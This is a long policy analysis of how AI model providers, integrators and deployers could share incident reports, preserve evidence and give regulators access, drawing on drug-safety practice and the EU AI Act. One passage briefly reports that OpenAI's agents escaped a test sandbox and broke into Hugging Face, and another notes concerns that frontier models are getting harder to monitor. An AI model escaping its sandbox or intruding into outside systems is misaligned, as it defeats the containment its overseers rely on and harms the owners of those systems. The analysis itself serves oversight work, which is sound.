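| Harm | Category of serious incident | Severity*; type of harm*; amount of harm; effects on rights | Deployer |
| People affected | Estimated number of users | Affected groups and their number | Deployer for its own site; integrator across its customers |
| Setting | Whether a professional user operated the system | Industry, business function, task, autonomy, scale of use, unintended use | Only the deployer for what its staff did; integrator for the rest |
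| Cause | Provider's preliminary findings, then the root cause | How the system relates to the incident*; links to training data, the model or interacting systems | Only the model provider for training data and the model's internals; integrator for interactions |
| Response | Remedies, further investigation, review of the risk assessment | Actions taken | Each company for its own actions |
| Other reports | Other laws under which a company has reported | No field | Each company for itself |

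The Commission's form has no field for prompts, outputs or logs, so the integrator would have to describe them in an open text box. The OECD framework requires supporting material but makes the system's name and version optional.

Neither format has a dedicated field for naming a model inside someone else's product. The Commission's form has a field labelled "Model", but it sits beside the catalogue number and seems to mean the product's model number. The form also refers to a "manufacturer", which suggests the Commission adapted it from a form for medical devices. The template by Sidhu and colleagues works better because it requires the model's name and version and lets the reporter repeat the section for each system involved.

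In the section for the provider's analysis, "provider" means the integrator, which may not know why the model failed, and there is no separate space for the model provider's findings. The OECD's questions about the model and its training data come closer to covering those findings, but a hospital could only guess at the answers. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may need additional guidelines to obtain such details from "specific actors with privileged access".

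The Commission's count of affected "users", if taken literally, could also leave out the patient who has the stroke, because only the hospital's staff use the letter tool. Sidhu and colleagues count users and non-users separately.

Integrators of high-risk systems will probably have to file something like the Commission's form, so a safety agreement could start from that form and add an annex for the logs, the model and the model provider's findings. The model provider reports to the AI Office on a different Commission form. According to act legal, that form has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so the annex should record the status of every message between the companies.

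### Personal data in transcripts

The faulty letter contains the patient's name, diagnoses and medicines. Under the GDPR, the hospital needs a legal basis to share personal data and a further justification to share health data. The companies' interest in fixing a product is not enough to justify sharing health data. Consent might be enough in some cases, but a patient recovering from a stroke may be unable to give it.

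It is often best for the integrator to invent a patient with a similar list of medicines and run the request again, rather than send the real letter. If the model also drops the blood thinner from the invented patient's letter, the model provider can investigate without seeing anyone's medical record.

When the invented case doesn't reproduce the fault, the hospital can remove names and dates and send only the relevant passage. However, Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from disguised data. Redaction can also remove the cause of the fault, such as an unusual character in the patient's name. The hospital should therefore keep the original and, where the law allows, let a few named investigators view it on its own system. The contract should prohibit the model provider from using the material to train models.

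The code of practice lets model providers redact their reports to the extent that other EU laws require, so privacy law doesn't excuse them from reporting altogether.

### Services that retain no customer data

If a customer has switched retention off, the simplest solution is for the integrator or deployer to keep the log on its own systems. The contract should require this, because their copy may be the only one.

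A model provider may doubt a log that only its customer has held. To check the customer's copy without storing the text, the provider could keep a digital fingerprint of each exchange, a short code computed from the text that changes if a single character does. Someone could still work out a short, predictable message from its fingerprint by trying enough guesses, so the provider should compute the fingerprint with a secret key. It should also keep the time, the model version and the settings. Customers would have to agree that keeping these records is compatible with the promise not to retain their data.

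Searching for similar incidents is harder because the provider cannot read discarded prompts. It could instead describe the suspected fault and ask customers to search their own logs. Each customer would return only a count, such as three omissions in 20,000 letters, not transcripts. Customers without logs could at least start watching for the fault.

### Trade secrets

Both sides have secrets to protect. The integrator may have spent years developing its standing instructions to the model, and the model provider may sell a competing product. The provider won't want to reveal its training data or the design of its safety filters.

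Most warnings don't require such details. The hospital needs to know that a version released on a certain date drops items from long lists when the letter is short, but not which training data caused the problem. The contract could require the provider to disclose the fault, the conditions that trigger it, the affected versions and the remedy, but let the provider withhold its methods.

The integrator can cut its instructions down to the few lines that reproduce the fault. If the provider needs the rest, the contract should limit access to the provider's safety staff and prohibit its product and sales teams from using the material. Sharing a secret under a duty of confidence doesn't normally end its legal protection. If the two companies blame each other and neither will show its evidence, an independent expert could examine the evidence from both and report only the conclusion.

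### Legal privilege

After a serious injury, lawyers may take over the investigation and advise the company to share nothing. Legal privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, and in the United States a company can lose that protection by showing the communications to an outsider. Companies with a shared legal interest can sometimes exchange privileged documents without losing the privilege, but an integrator and a model provider may not have that shared interest, since they may end up suing each other.

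The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that legal privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Privilege therefore doesn't protect the model's version, the prompt or the missing medicine, no matter who writes them down. Privilege may not cover a report that lawyers request, either. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report that its lawyers had requested after a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway.

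Each company's engineers should therefore write a factual report for the other company, covering what happened, how they tested it and what they changed. Its lawyers should assess liability in a separate document that stays private. The contract should require the factual report in writing, since a company that fears a lawsuit might otherwise tell its engineers to report only by telephone.

The contract can also copy a disclaimer from the Commission's draft form, under which submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. The disclaimer wouldn't stop a court from considering the facts in the report.

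### Competition law

A model provider's customers often compete with one another. If the provider tells one maker of hospital software about a rival's failure, it could reveal commercially sensitive information. Competition authorities in the EU and the United States are wary of "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier rather than directly.

A safety warning needs very little of the information that raises competition concerns. The provider should describe the fault and leave out any customer's name, prices, sales figures and plans. It should send the warning at the same time to every customer that may be affected, so that none gains an advantage. Each customer should then decide for itself whether to suspend its product or change its price. The provider would run a much greater legal risk by recommending the same commercial response to all customers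 than by recommending a technical fix.

Leaving out a deployer's name doesn't always hide its identity. If only three companies sell letter-writing tools to hospitals, a warning about "a hospital letter product" would let the other two guess whose failed. "Document drafting with long lists" would reveal less and would also alert customers outside medicine. If the more specific description is necessary to prevent injuries, the provider should use it and record why.

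### What a preservation clause must cover

The companies can only exchange evidence that still exists. act legal explains the Commission's concern that the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a model provider learns of an incident. A preservation clause should therefore take effect when any of the companies first suspects serious harm, and should cover:

- the prompts, outputs, retrieved documents, tool actions and filter results for the incident and a reasonable period around it
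- the integrator's code, settings and standing instructions as they were at the time
- the version of the model that answered, with its filters, in a form the provider can still run for tests
- a dated record of updates to the model and the product
- the deployer's record of the human checks, the outcome and any corrections
- support tickets and messages about the fault
- copies held by cloud resellers and other subcontractors

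The clause must override automatic deletion and the deletion terms in the providers' standard contracts. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a way that lets investigators detect tampering, and recording who opens the logs.

Preserving evidence should not delay an urgent fix. The integrator can copy the logs and settings, tell the authorities where Article 73 requires it, and then switch to a safer version. A repair can easily spoil evidence, and the European Commission's draft guidance lists software updates, new configurations, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files among the changes that could do so. A model provider can reduce the conflict between repair and preservation by withdrawing a faulty version from customers while keeping it available to its own investigators.

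"Until the investigation ends" is too vague for a contract, because the companies may finish months before a regulator or a court does. A clearer rule would require the companies to keep the evidence until they have sent their final reports, the authorities have closed the case and any legal claims have ended or expired. The code of practice requires model providers to keep the incident documentation they gather for at least five years, but it doesn't plainly require them to keep every raw log that long. If the evidence includes medical records, the companies should review at intervals whether they still need the unredacted originals.

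Logs can't help an investigation if they are gone before anyone suspects a problem. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, integrators and deployers will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but that duty does not cover the model provider. The agreement should set a normal retention period for all three, based on how long the harm usually takes to appear. A few weeks might be enough for an emergency dispatch system, because people notice a late fire engine at once. A recruitment tool that rejects qualified applicants could need a year or more, because the pattern may emerge only after many rounds of hiring.

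## Checking and enforcing the agreement

Safety reports can go missing for ordinary reasons, such as when somebody emails a case to a person who has left or logs it under the wrong product. Drug companies that work together look for lost reports by regularly comparing their records, a process called reconciliation. They also measure reporting delays and audit each other's work. AI companies could copy most of these checks, but the agreement would also have to deal with companies that prefer not to learn about safety problems.

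### Reconciliation

Partners usually reconcile on a fixed schedule, such as once a month, in five steps:

1. Each company sends the other a list of the cases it sent and received, with case numbers and dates.
2. They match the cases by number, then use other details to match any that remain.
3. They ask each other about every case that appears on only one list.
4. They resend missing cases, fix wrong entries and file any overdue reports.
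5. They record the result and the cause of each loss.

Suppose company B in Japan lists 120 cases that it sent to company A in March, and A lists 119 that it received. The totals differ by one, but only 113 case numbers match. Seven cases appear only on B's list and six only on A's.

| What the companies find | Only on B's list | Only on A's list |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped the case number | 4 | 4 |
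| B sent the case on 31 March and A logged it on 1 April | 1 | 0 |
| The case never reached A | 2 | 0 |
| A received the case, but B never logged sending it | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

The totals differ by one, but two records are missing from A's database and two from B's log. Comparing only the totals would have hidden most of these gaps.

Monthly reconciliation is too slow for urgent cases. If the companies take eight days to compare their lists, a case that B sent on 1 March could stay lost until 8 April, long after a 15-day deadline. For serious cases, A should confirm each report within a day, and B should call if no confirmation arrives.

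The letter tool's integrator and the model provider could follow the same steps. They should also reconcile warnings by having each integrator confirm which ones it received and passed on to deployers. An integrator with nothing to report should send an empty list. Otherwise the provider can't tell whether there was nothing to report that month or the reporting form was broken.

### Measuring lateness

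An agreement should require a date for every handover, so that the companies can see who caused a delay. The TGA's *FOI 26-2678* (2026), a release of inspection reports by Australia's medicines regulator, describes a 2023 example in which a distribution partner took 20 days to forward a serious case, longer than its agreement allowed. The licence holder then took another 15 days to file it, so the report, due on day 15, reached the regulator on day 35.

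A contractor investigated the partner's delay and drew up a plan to prevent another, but nobody did the same for the licence holder's own 15-day delay. The inspectors accepted that the holder could no longer meet the deadline, but noted that it had added to the delay. The holder promised to prioritise cases that reach it late.

The most common measure is the share of reports filed on time, but it leaves out cases not yet filed. The FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), a warning letter to the Danish drug maker's American arm, describes a consumer who reported suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide. Novo Nordisk received the report on 9 December 2024, and its procedures required medical review by day 10. The review took place on 3 February 2025, during an FDA inspection, and the company filed two days later, 43 days past the deadline. A daily list of open cases would have shown the overdue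 review in December.

A company can also improve its record of reporting on time by rejecting cases. Novo Nordisk's procedures let staff reject a report if the person who made it thought the drug had not caused the problem. Staff rejected a report of a disabling stroke for this reason, although American rules required the company to report it. Partners should therefore track how many cases each company rejects and review a sample of them.

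### Audits and corrective action

Reconciliation can't find a case that is on neither list. If the integrator's helpdesk closes a ticket about a missing blood thinner without recognising it as a safety report, somebody has to read the tickets to find it. Auditors can do this by sampling. If one ticket in 100 contains a missed report, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one:

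1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If a problem occurs in one ticket per 1,000, auditors would need to read about 3,000 tickets to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They could reduce the work by first searching for words such as "hospital" or "injured", although this would miss some reports.

Auditors also need the original records, because comparing accepted cases would not reveal reports that were wrongly rejected. Novo Nordisk's call-centre contractors rejected reports, including one of a death, on the grounds that the reports lacked details identifying the patient. FDA investigators found such details in the source documents.

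When an audit finds a fault, the companies usually agree on a corrective and preventive action plan. It identifies the cause and sets out how they will repair the damage and prevent a recurrence, with a named person and a date for each step. Novo Nordisk replaced its call-centre contractor in October 2023 and produced new training material, but still rejected valid cases. It also closed a separate investigation without confirming that it had sent the missing reports to the FDA. An AI agreement should require a plan to stay open until somebody has tested the repair, for example by checking a sample of new cases three months later.

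A model provider can't audit thousands of integrators, but it could audit those whose products are most likely to injure somebody and choose a few others at random. Integrators could share the cost of one independent auditor for the provider. Relevant audit results should reach other customers. MHRA's *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)* guidance expects drug companies to share inspection reports with their service providers, so that those providers can check whether the same fault affects other clients.

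Some partnered drug companies also have a joint safety committee, with members from both companies who review late cases, settle disagreements and discuss possible new risks. A model provider could set up a committee with each of its largest medical customers and create a shared one for smaller integrators. The committees should have no power to withhold a legally required report.

### Checks that software can do

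Many of these checks could run through the model provider's API, the interface that integrators' software already uses to call the model.

| Check | What software can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Confirm each report at once and raise an alarm if no confirmation arrives | Respond to the alarm |
| Reconciliation | Exchange lists every day and match case numbers | Explain the differences |
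| Lateness | Date each handover and list cases close to their deadline | Find out why cases are late |
| Intake | Flag messages that mention injury, and send marked test reports to see whether they arrive | Judge whether a message describes harm |
| Rejected cases | Count them and select a random sample | Reread the original messages |
| Model version | Compare the integrator's log with the provider's release dates | Judge whether a change contributed to the harm |
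| Corrective action | Remind the person responsible and store the evidence | Decide whether the repair worked |

Once built, daily matching would cost little and would reveal most lost reports within a day or two. Singer and colleagues suggest a blockchain, a shared ledger on which both partners could trace every case, but warn that it would be complex and that both would have to pay for it. For two companies, automatic receipts would probably be enough, though neither system can trace a complaint that nobody entered.

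### What inspectors find

UK inspection statistics show that drug companies have trouble managing their partners, but they do not show how often agreements fail. The table draws on five editions of the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report*, each covering a year from April to March. A critical finding is a fault that harmed patients, posed a potential risk to public health or seriously broke the rules. A major finding is a fault that could do any of these, and a minor finding is one that probably would not.

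| Year | Inspections | Critical | Major | Minor | Findings related to partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 56 | 19 | 192 | 172 | Contracts and agreements made up about 8% of major findings |
| 2016/17 | 37 | 6 | 150 | 84 | Contracts and agreements were the second most common subject of minor findings |
| 2018/19 | 18 | 4 | 78 | 38 | One critical finding included poor oversight of an important service provider |
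| 2019/20 | 22 | 5 | 76 | 46 | Two major findings concerned audit plans that left out relevant work, such as that of partners |
| 2021/22 | 32 | 6 | 72 | 91 | No separate count |

The figures don't show a trend in partner agreements, because the MHRA picks companies to inspect partly by risk and has changed its categories. By 2021/22, the most recent year listed on its *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present* page, it was dividing the subject between two categories. One includes safety data exchange agreements and the other includes pharmacovigilance contracts, and the MHRA didn't publish a count for either. The MHRA's *FOI 23/300* (2023) counts 51 findings since April 2012 about patient support programmes, the kind of programme behind Roche's unassessed reports.

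Poor follow-up is a recurring problem. In 2019/20, nine of the 11 major findings about audits and the handling of known faults concerned corrective action. Some corrective plans were long overdue, and others did not address the cause of the problem.

Inspectors rarely visit licence holders' partners. EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025) records 59 inspections that year under the EU's programme for human medicines with EU-wide licences, only six of them at the site of a subcontractor, licensing partner or affiliate. The ten inspections requested by the agency's medicines committee produced 87 findings, none of them critical. The MHRA tried inspecting service providers separately but decided that a routine programme was not viable, so it mostly examines their work when it inspects licence holders.

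Penalties are also rare in the UK. A critical finding usually leads to another inspection within 12 to 18 months, and the MHRA reports adequate progress in most of the re-inspections it has brought forward. Its public list of infringement notices has one entry, from 2013. In the US, FDLI's *Inside Warning Letters* (2025) found an average of 124 days between the end of an inspection and the warning letter, although FDA procedures imply about 30 working days. Novo Nordisk's letter came 13 months after its inspection. Even in an industry with regular inspections, partners can't rely on a regulator to find lost reports in time to protect patients.

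### Negotiation, upkeep and termination

Some failures begin before the companies sign anything. TransCelerate BioPharma finds that the staff who arrange business deals often involve the safety department late because they don't know when to. Negotiations then take longer because the partners repeat steps, leave out people whose approval they need, or discover that they understand the deal differently. A late agreement can delay a clinical trial or a product launch. TransCelerate recommends an opening meeting with a clear agenda, a list of who is responsible for what, and a shared timetable.

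An AI integrator could have the same trouble if its engineers choose a model and launch a product before anyone asks who will handle injuries. The agreement should be in place before the first deployer uses the product.

The companies also have to keep the agreement up to date. TransCelerate recommends periodic reviews and provides a checklist that can also serve as proof for inspectors. An annual review may be too infrequent for AI, so the companies should also review the agreement when the integrator changes model, gives an agent new powers or starts selling to hospitals. They should test the emergency telephone numbers more than once a year.

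Ending a contract is particularly risky because the people who know where the records are may stop cooperating. In one critical finding from 2016/17, the MHRA reported that a company had changed its safety contractor and lost access to its own records and written procedures. A contractor whose contract had ended was also still doing safety work without the company's supervision. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance unravelled* (2024) describes a case study in which a dispute between a licence holder and its contractor threatened patient safety. The inspectors advised planning in advance how essential safety work would continue.

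AI products can also cause harm that comes to light after a contract ends. A hospital might discover in June that a letter written in March left out a medicine, although the integrator changed model providers in April. Several duties should therefore survive termination:

- Both companies forward late reports and answer questions about earlier incidents.
- The model provider warns former customers about faults in versions they used.
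- Both keep the evidence for open cases.
- They complete a final reconciliation before either loses access to shared systems.

The same duties should apply if the provider suspends the customer, because a customer that has lost access to the model may still hold the only record of an injury.

### Why a company might stay silent

Checks work best on companies that want to find missing reports. But a report makes a company aware of a possible harm, which can expose it to liability. If an integrator writes that its tool may have caused a stroke and keeps selling the tool, a lawyer can ask why.

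A company that cares only about money will report an incident when:

*p* × *S* > *R*

Here *p* is the chance that somebody discovers the integrator's silence, *S* is what the integrator would then lose, and *R* is the expected cost of reporting. *R* includes staff time, additional lawsuits and lost customers, minus any benefit such as help with a repair. Suppose reporting would cost the integrator $50,000 and being caught would cost $400,000. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is $40,000, so the integrator stays quiet. If better checks raise the chance to 20 percent, that cost rises to $80,000 and the integrator reports.

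The integrator could also avoid learning about incidents. Suppose it would lose only $100,000 if an incident it hadn't noticed were discovered, because it could plead ignorance. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss is $20,000, less than the $50,000 cost of reporting. The integrator would report an incident it knew about, but it saves money by not looking for incidents. A higher penalty for concealment won't change that, because the integrator can't conceal an incident it doesn't know about.

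The solution is to penalise companies for failing to look for safety problems. The FDA did this in its letter to Novo Nordisk, which cited the company for inadequate procedures as well as unsent reports. An AI agreement could likewise make it a breach for a company not to screen its support tickets, even if nobody could prove that it had missed a particular injury.

Model providers may have even stronger reasons to stay silent. A warning to thousands of customers could bring thousands of complaints, so *R* is high. If each customer has seen only one odd answer, *p* is low, because nobody outside the provider can see the pattern. Discovery would be more likely if customers compared their cases through a shared hub.

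Real companies also care about patients, their reputation and the law, so many would report even when the formula predicts they won't. The formula is still useful for testing whether a contract makes reporting easier or harder.

### Remedies

A no-fault reporting clause lowers *R*. Under it, the companies agree that a report is not an admission of fault and that neither will punish the other for making one. If $20,000 of the integrator's $50,000 cost came from fear of the model provider's reaction, the clause would reduce the cost to $30,000. The integrator would then report even with a 10 percent chance of discovery. But staying ignorant would still cost less, so the contract also needs a duty to look for problems. The no-fault clause can't stop the stroke patient from suing, and it shouldn't excuse the fault itself.

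An indemnity that depends on timely notice gives the integrator a financial reason to report. For example, the model provider might promise to share the cost of injury claims if the integrator reports within five days. But with a strict cut-off, an integrator that missed the deadline would lose its cover and have less reason to report at all. It would be better to reduce the payment by the amount of harm the delay caused, so that a late report is always worth more than none. Failure to report should also fall outside the usual liability caps, which could otherwise keep damages too low to deter it.

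Suspension of access is the most powerful penalty a model provider has, and the most likely to discourage reports. Suppose the integrator would lose $1 million if the provider cut it off, and believes that a report carries a 10 percent risk of this. That adds $100,000 to the expected cost of reporting, raising it to $150,000. Silence costs only $80,000 even with the better checks, so the integrator doesn't report. Fear of suspension may deter reports even if the provider has never suspended anyone for reporting.

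The provider should promise in the contract not to suspend a customer for making an honest report. The promise can't be absolute, since a report may reveal a danger that the provider has to stop. In that case, the provider should restrict only the dangerous function where possible, offer an earlier version of the model and give its reasons in writing. It could reserve full suspension for customers that conceal serious harm or refuse to fix it. The staff who receive safety reports should be separate from those who enforce the usage policy.

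Insurers could require prompt notice of incidents and regular checks of support tickets as conditions of cover. Companies that failed to report incidents or look for them would then risk losing cover, including small companies that a model provider never audits. Raising the premium after every report would discourage reporting, so insurers would do better to base the price on how well a company's checks work. Liability policies also often forbid customers to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so the policy should expressly allow factual safety reports.

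Only legislation can protect a company from people who haven't signed the contract. A statute could prevent claimants from using a safety report as an admission of fault, while leaving them free to prove the same facts from logs and medical records. A wider immunity would encourage more reports but weaken injured people's claims. A statute could also impose fines on companies that fail to report and protect employees who reveal the failure. Whistleblowers make such failures more likely to be discovered, even when both companies would prefer to keep quiet. After a tip, the MHRA may inspect a drug company with little or no notice.

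## Regulators' access to reports, records and contracts

Reconciliation and audits let two companies check each other's work, but they do little to help a regulator if both companies want to withhold information. EU medicines regulators can therefore read the companies' safety agreements and inspect their records and premises. AI regulators have some similar powers, but several authorities share them, and usually none can examine the whole supply chain.

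### The pharmacovigilance system master file

Each company licensed to sell medicines in the EU must keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes how it monitors the safety of its medicines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) sets out the contents. The file identifies the qualified person in charge and describes the sites where staff collect and assess reports, the databases they use and the work the company has subcontracted. An annex lists the company's scheduled and completed audits and its subcontracts, with the products and territories each subcontract covers.

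The licence holder remains fully responsible for the file's accuracy, including the parts about a contractor's work. It must keep the file in the EU, ready for immediate inspection. If inspectors ask for a copy, the licence holder must supply it within seven calendar days under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module III* (2014).

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module II* (2012), a consultation draft, proposed that companies include in such a file copies of signed agreements for the most significant delegated work and produce any other contract on request. It also asked for charts showing how promptly the company had filed its reports over the past year, and a worldwide list of support programmes through which reports of harm might arrive. A complete list would have pointed inspectors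 to Roche's American patient support programme, the source of about 80,000 unassessed reports.

### Inspecting partners and subcontractors

Inspectors can use the list of contracts to identify other companies to inspect. *Title XI Supervision and Sanctions* of EU medicines law lets authorities inspect the premises and records of any firm that a licence holder employs for safety monitoring. The European Medicines Agency extends this to any party that does such work "in conjunction with" the holder, which seems wide enough to include a licensing partner. Inspections can cover sites outside the EU, and inspectors can interview staff and examine the safety database remotely.

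During routine visits, inspectors check whether the contracts reflect who does what and whether the companies keep to them. They may visit a company sooner if it subcontracts safety work or has recently changed contractors. They may also visit because they suspect a problem, for example if a company's reports don't match other sources of information.

The 2014 guideline had a weakness because it expected the licence holder to make sure a contractor agreed to an inspection beforehand. The European Commission addressed this in its 2025 amendment. Subcontracts must now include arrangements for audits and inspections, and the contractor must agree to both. Authorities may inspect a contractor even if its contract omits these terms, so that a badly drafted contract does not obstruct an inspection.

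The most useful feature of the drug rules for AI is that the inspector's power comes from the law, and the contract makes sure the contractor knows about it. A contractual promise of access would still help when the contractor is in a country where EU inspectors can't require access by law.

Inspectors also hold licence holders responsible for software they buy. The European Medicines Agency's *Coordination of pharmacovigilance inspections* page reports a growing number of questions about how much testing a company must do if the supplier has already tested the system. Inspectors have recorded failings in this area, and the agency's answer begins with the rule that the licence holder keeps full responsibility. An integrator that relied on a model provider's test results could expect similar questions.

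### What national authorities can demand under the AI Act

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an integrator will have to give the national authority its technical documentation on request, along with any automatic logs under its control. Article 74 also gives authorities access to the data used to develop a high-risk system. They can demand source code if other ways of checking the system have failed or proved insufficient.

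The phrase "under its control" could exclude important evidence. If a cloud reseller holds the only log of the fire brigade's emergency call, the integrator might truthfully say it has nothing to hand over. That answer would be much harder to defend if a contract entitled the integrator to a copy.

The Act has no close equivalent of the master file. The technical documentation must explain how the integrator used other companies' pre-trained models, but the Act doesn't require a list of safety agreements or of the companies that handle incident reports. The simplest remedy would be to put that list in the plan for monitoring a system after sale, which is already part of the documentation. The Commission must publish a template for the plan by September 2027 and could include a field for the list.

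Authorities can probably already ask for the written agreement between an integrator and a model provider. EU product safety law lets them demand relevant information about a product's supply chain. They also need to see the agreement to decide whether it satisfies Article 25(4), now that a breach can lead to a fine.

Other public bodies have indirect access. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, an equality body investigating a recruitment tool can ask the market surveillance authority for the documentation it needs. If the authority doesn't have the documentation, it must, where necessary, request it from the provider or deployer.

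### The AI Office's powers over models and systems

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand a model provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission test the model through an API or by other means, including access to source code, if the provider's answers are insufficient or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

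The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office a second set of powers, over AI systems that share a maker with their model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. As well as receiving serious incident reports about the high-risk systems in this group, it can:

- order a company to provide access to its system and explain how it works
- order it to retain data and documents
- enter its premises in the EU, copy records and question staff
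- inspect remotely

The AI Office may begin with a simple request. A company can decline to answer it but can be fined for a misleading answer. If the AI Office issues a formal decision instead, the company must answer. If it continues to refuse, it can face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

The power to order retention could matter most after an accident, because a company keeps deleting records on its ordinary schedule while officials prepare their questions. Articles 91 and 92 contain no equally explicit power for models. If an integrator built the system on another company's model, the AI Office could ask the model provider for its logs but might be unable to order it to stop deleting them. The preservation clause in a safety agreement would then be the main protection against deletion.

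### Evidence split between authorities

The table shows which authority supervises each part of the supply chain. The authority depends on who made the system, who uses it and what it is for.

| Situation | Deployer's records | Integrator's or system provider's records | Model provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company makes the model and the system, and uses the system itself | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
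| One company makes both, and another organisation uses the system | National authority | AI Office | AI Office |
| Different companies make the model and the system | National authority | National authority | AI Office |
| One company makes both for an exempt use, such as critical infrastructure | National authority | National authority | AI Office |

The exemptions also cover the administration of justice and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Under a separate rule for the largest platforms, the AI Office supervises a system regardless of who made its model.

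The AI Office's power over deployers covers only companies in the model provider's own group, but even providers that build both the model and the tool usually sell to companies outside their group. If a provider sells its own recruitment tool to a bank, for example, the AI Office can examine the model and the tool, but national authorities still supervise the bank's records of rejected applicants.

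The division is harder to manage in the fire brigade's case, where the integrator and model provider are separate companies. The national authority can get the emergency call, the ranking and the integrator's settings. Suppose these show that the software sent the model a correct description of the fire and that the model ranked it below a blocked drain. The authority needs to know whether a recent update caused the mistake, but the integrator can't tell it.

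If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get information about the model and failed, Article 75(3) of the AI Act lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which can enforce access. The AI Office has up to 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. But Article 73 requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of the incident report, so the authority may have to decide whether to restrict the software more than three weeks before it receives that information.

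*The Law of Stop* argues that authorities and independent evaluators need enforceable access to the evidence on which a decision to halt an AI system depends. None of the 40 legal and policy instruments it surveys fully specifies what companies must preserve when someone stops a system. In the meantime, a contract could help by requiring the model provider to answer the national authority's questions directly. The authority would go through the AI Office only if the provider failed to do so.

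When national authorities suspect that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the Act, they can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office has up to four months to tell them whether it will. That wait may be acceptable for a long-running discrimination case, but it would be far too slow if a faulty product were still injuring people.

The Commission, which enforces both the AI Act and the EU's rules for large online platforms, can also be unable to use information it already has. The preamble to the 2026 amendments says that it may use evidence gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A report about a chatbot inside a large search engine might therefore reach the Commission under one law when it is needed to enforce the other.

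Medicines regulators avoid some of this confusion. For a medicine with an EU-wide licence, the authority in the country where the company keeps its master file inspects on behalf of the whole EU. AI authorities could similarly choose one authority to lead each investigation, though the Act would still limit what each authority could demand.

### What American states receive

In California, a developer's report of a critical safety incident must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. The public can't obtain it through a records request. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without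 company names.

California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the state's AI law, including a failure to report. But the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no specific power to demand a model's logs or a company's contracts, and it doesn't require anyone to send reports to integrators that use the model.

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI in July 2026, argue that reports with so little detail don't let a government judge how worried to be. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, an official would have needed to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether their safeguards resembled those on public models, and how OpenAI planned to resume testing safely. OpenAI published a summary voluntarily, but companies that disclose information voluntarily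 invite more scrutiny than if they had stayed silent.

Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits on sharing in some state laws, which restrict what an agency can do with developers' assessments of their own internal use of AI. A state office may then have evidence of a national security risk but be unable to give it to people equipped to respond. They want governments to share such information, including with close allies, as long as it can remain confidential.

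There is a reasonable case for keeping the initial reporting duty light. If every report required a full technical investigation, lawmakers would have to limit reporting to a few extreme events, and engineers might spend the first day writing to officials instead of containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena accept much of this argument and would let companies send a simple notice first and give the details once the incident is over or when officials ask. Less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports, and some laws could allow companies to combine cases and remove names.

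They also warn that a badly designed duty can discourage safety work. If a company has to report only the problems it finds during risk assessments, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid reporting by assessing less.

The criticism is compatible with the case for light reporting duties if the first report is short and the agency can demand more detail later. This works only if someone has kept the details. A safety agreement would help because the provider and deployer would already have collected the prompts, settings and model version for each other.

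### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been. According to Uuk, it also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The request for a count suggests that the Commission did not think the reports it had received gave a full picture. Many events may also have fallen outside the definition of a serious incident.

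A model provider can count only the incidents it knows about. If the hospital and its integrator never told OpenAI or Anthropic about the stroke, the provider could honestly tell the Commission everything it knew and still leave the stroke out.

Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow up its questions with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. An official could, for example, compare a model provider's answers with integrators' incident records.

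### Clauses that keep access open

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms allow disclosures that the law requires, but give voluntary reports less protection. A safety agreement should protect both equally. The table gives suggested wording for five clauses.

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | "Nothing in this agreement prevents or delays a report of possible harm to a public authority, whether or not the law requires it." |
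| Filing alone | "Either company may file without the other's consent. It will send the other a copy within one day unless the authority objects." |
| Records | "Each company will give an authority relevant records within seven days of a request, or 24 hours if people are still at risk." |
| Whistleblowers | "Neither company will penalise a person, or ask the other to do so, for an honest report to an authority." |
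| The contract | "Either company may show this agreement to an authority, and its safety terms to affected deployers." |

The word "delays" in the confidentiality clause matters because Anthropic, under its terms, expects a customer to cooperate with efforts to narrow a disclosure. A company could still mark trade secrets in its report, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect them. Privacy law would still limit what patient information the companies could send.

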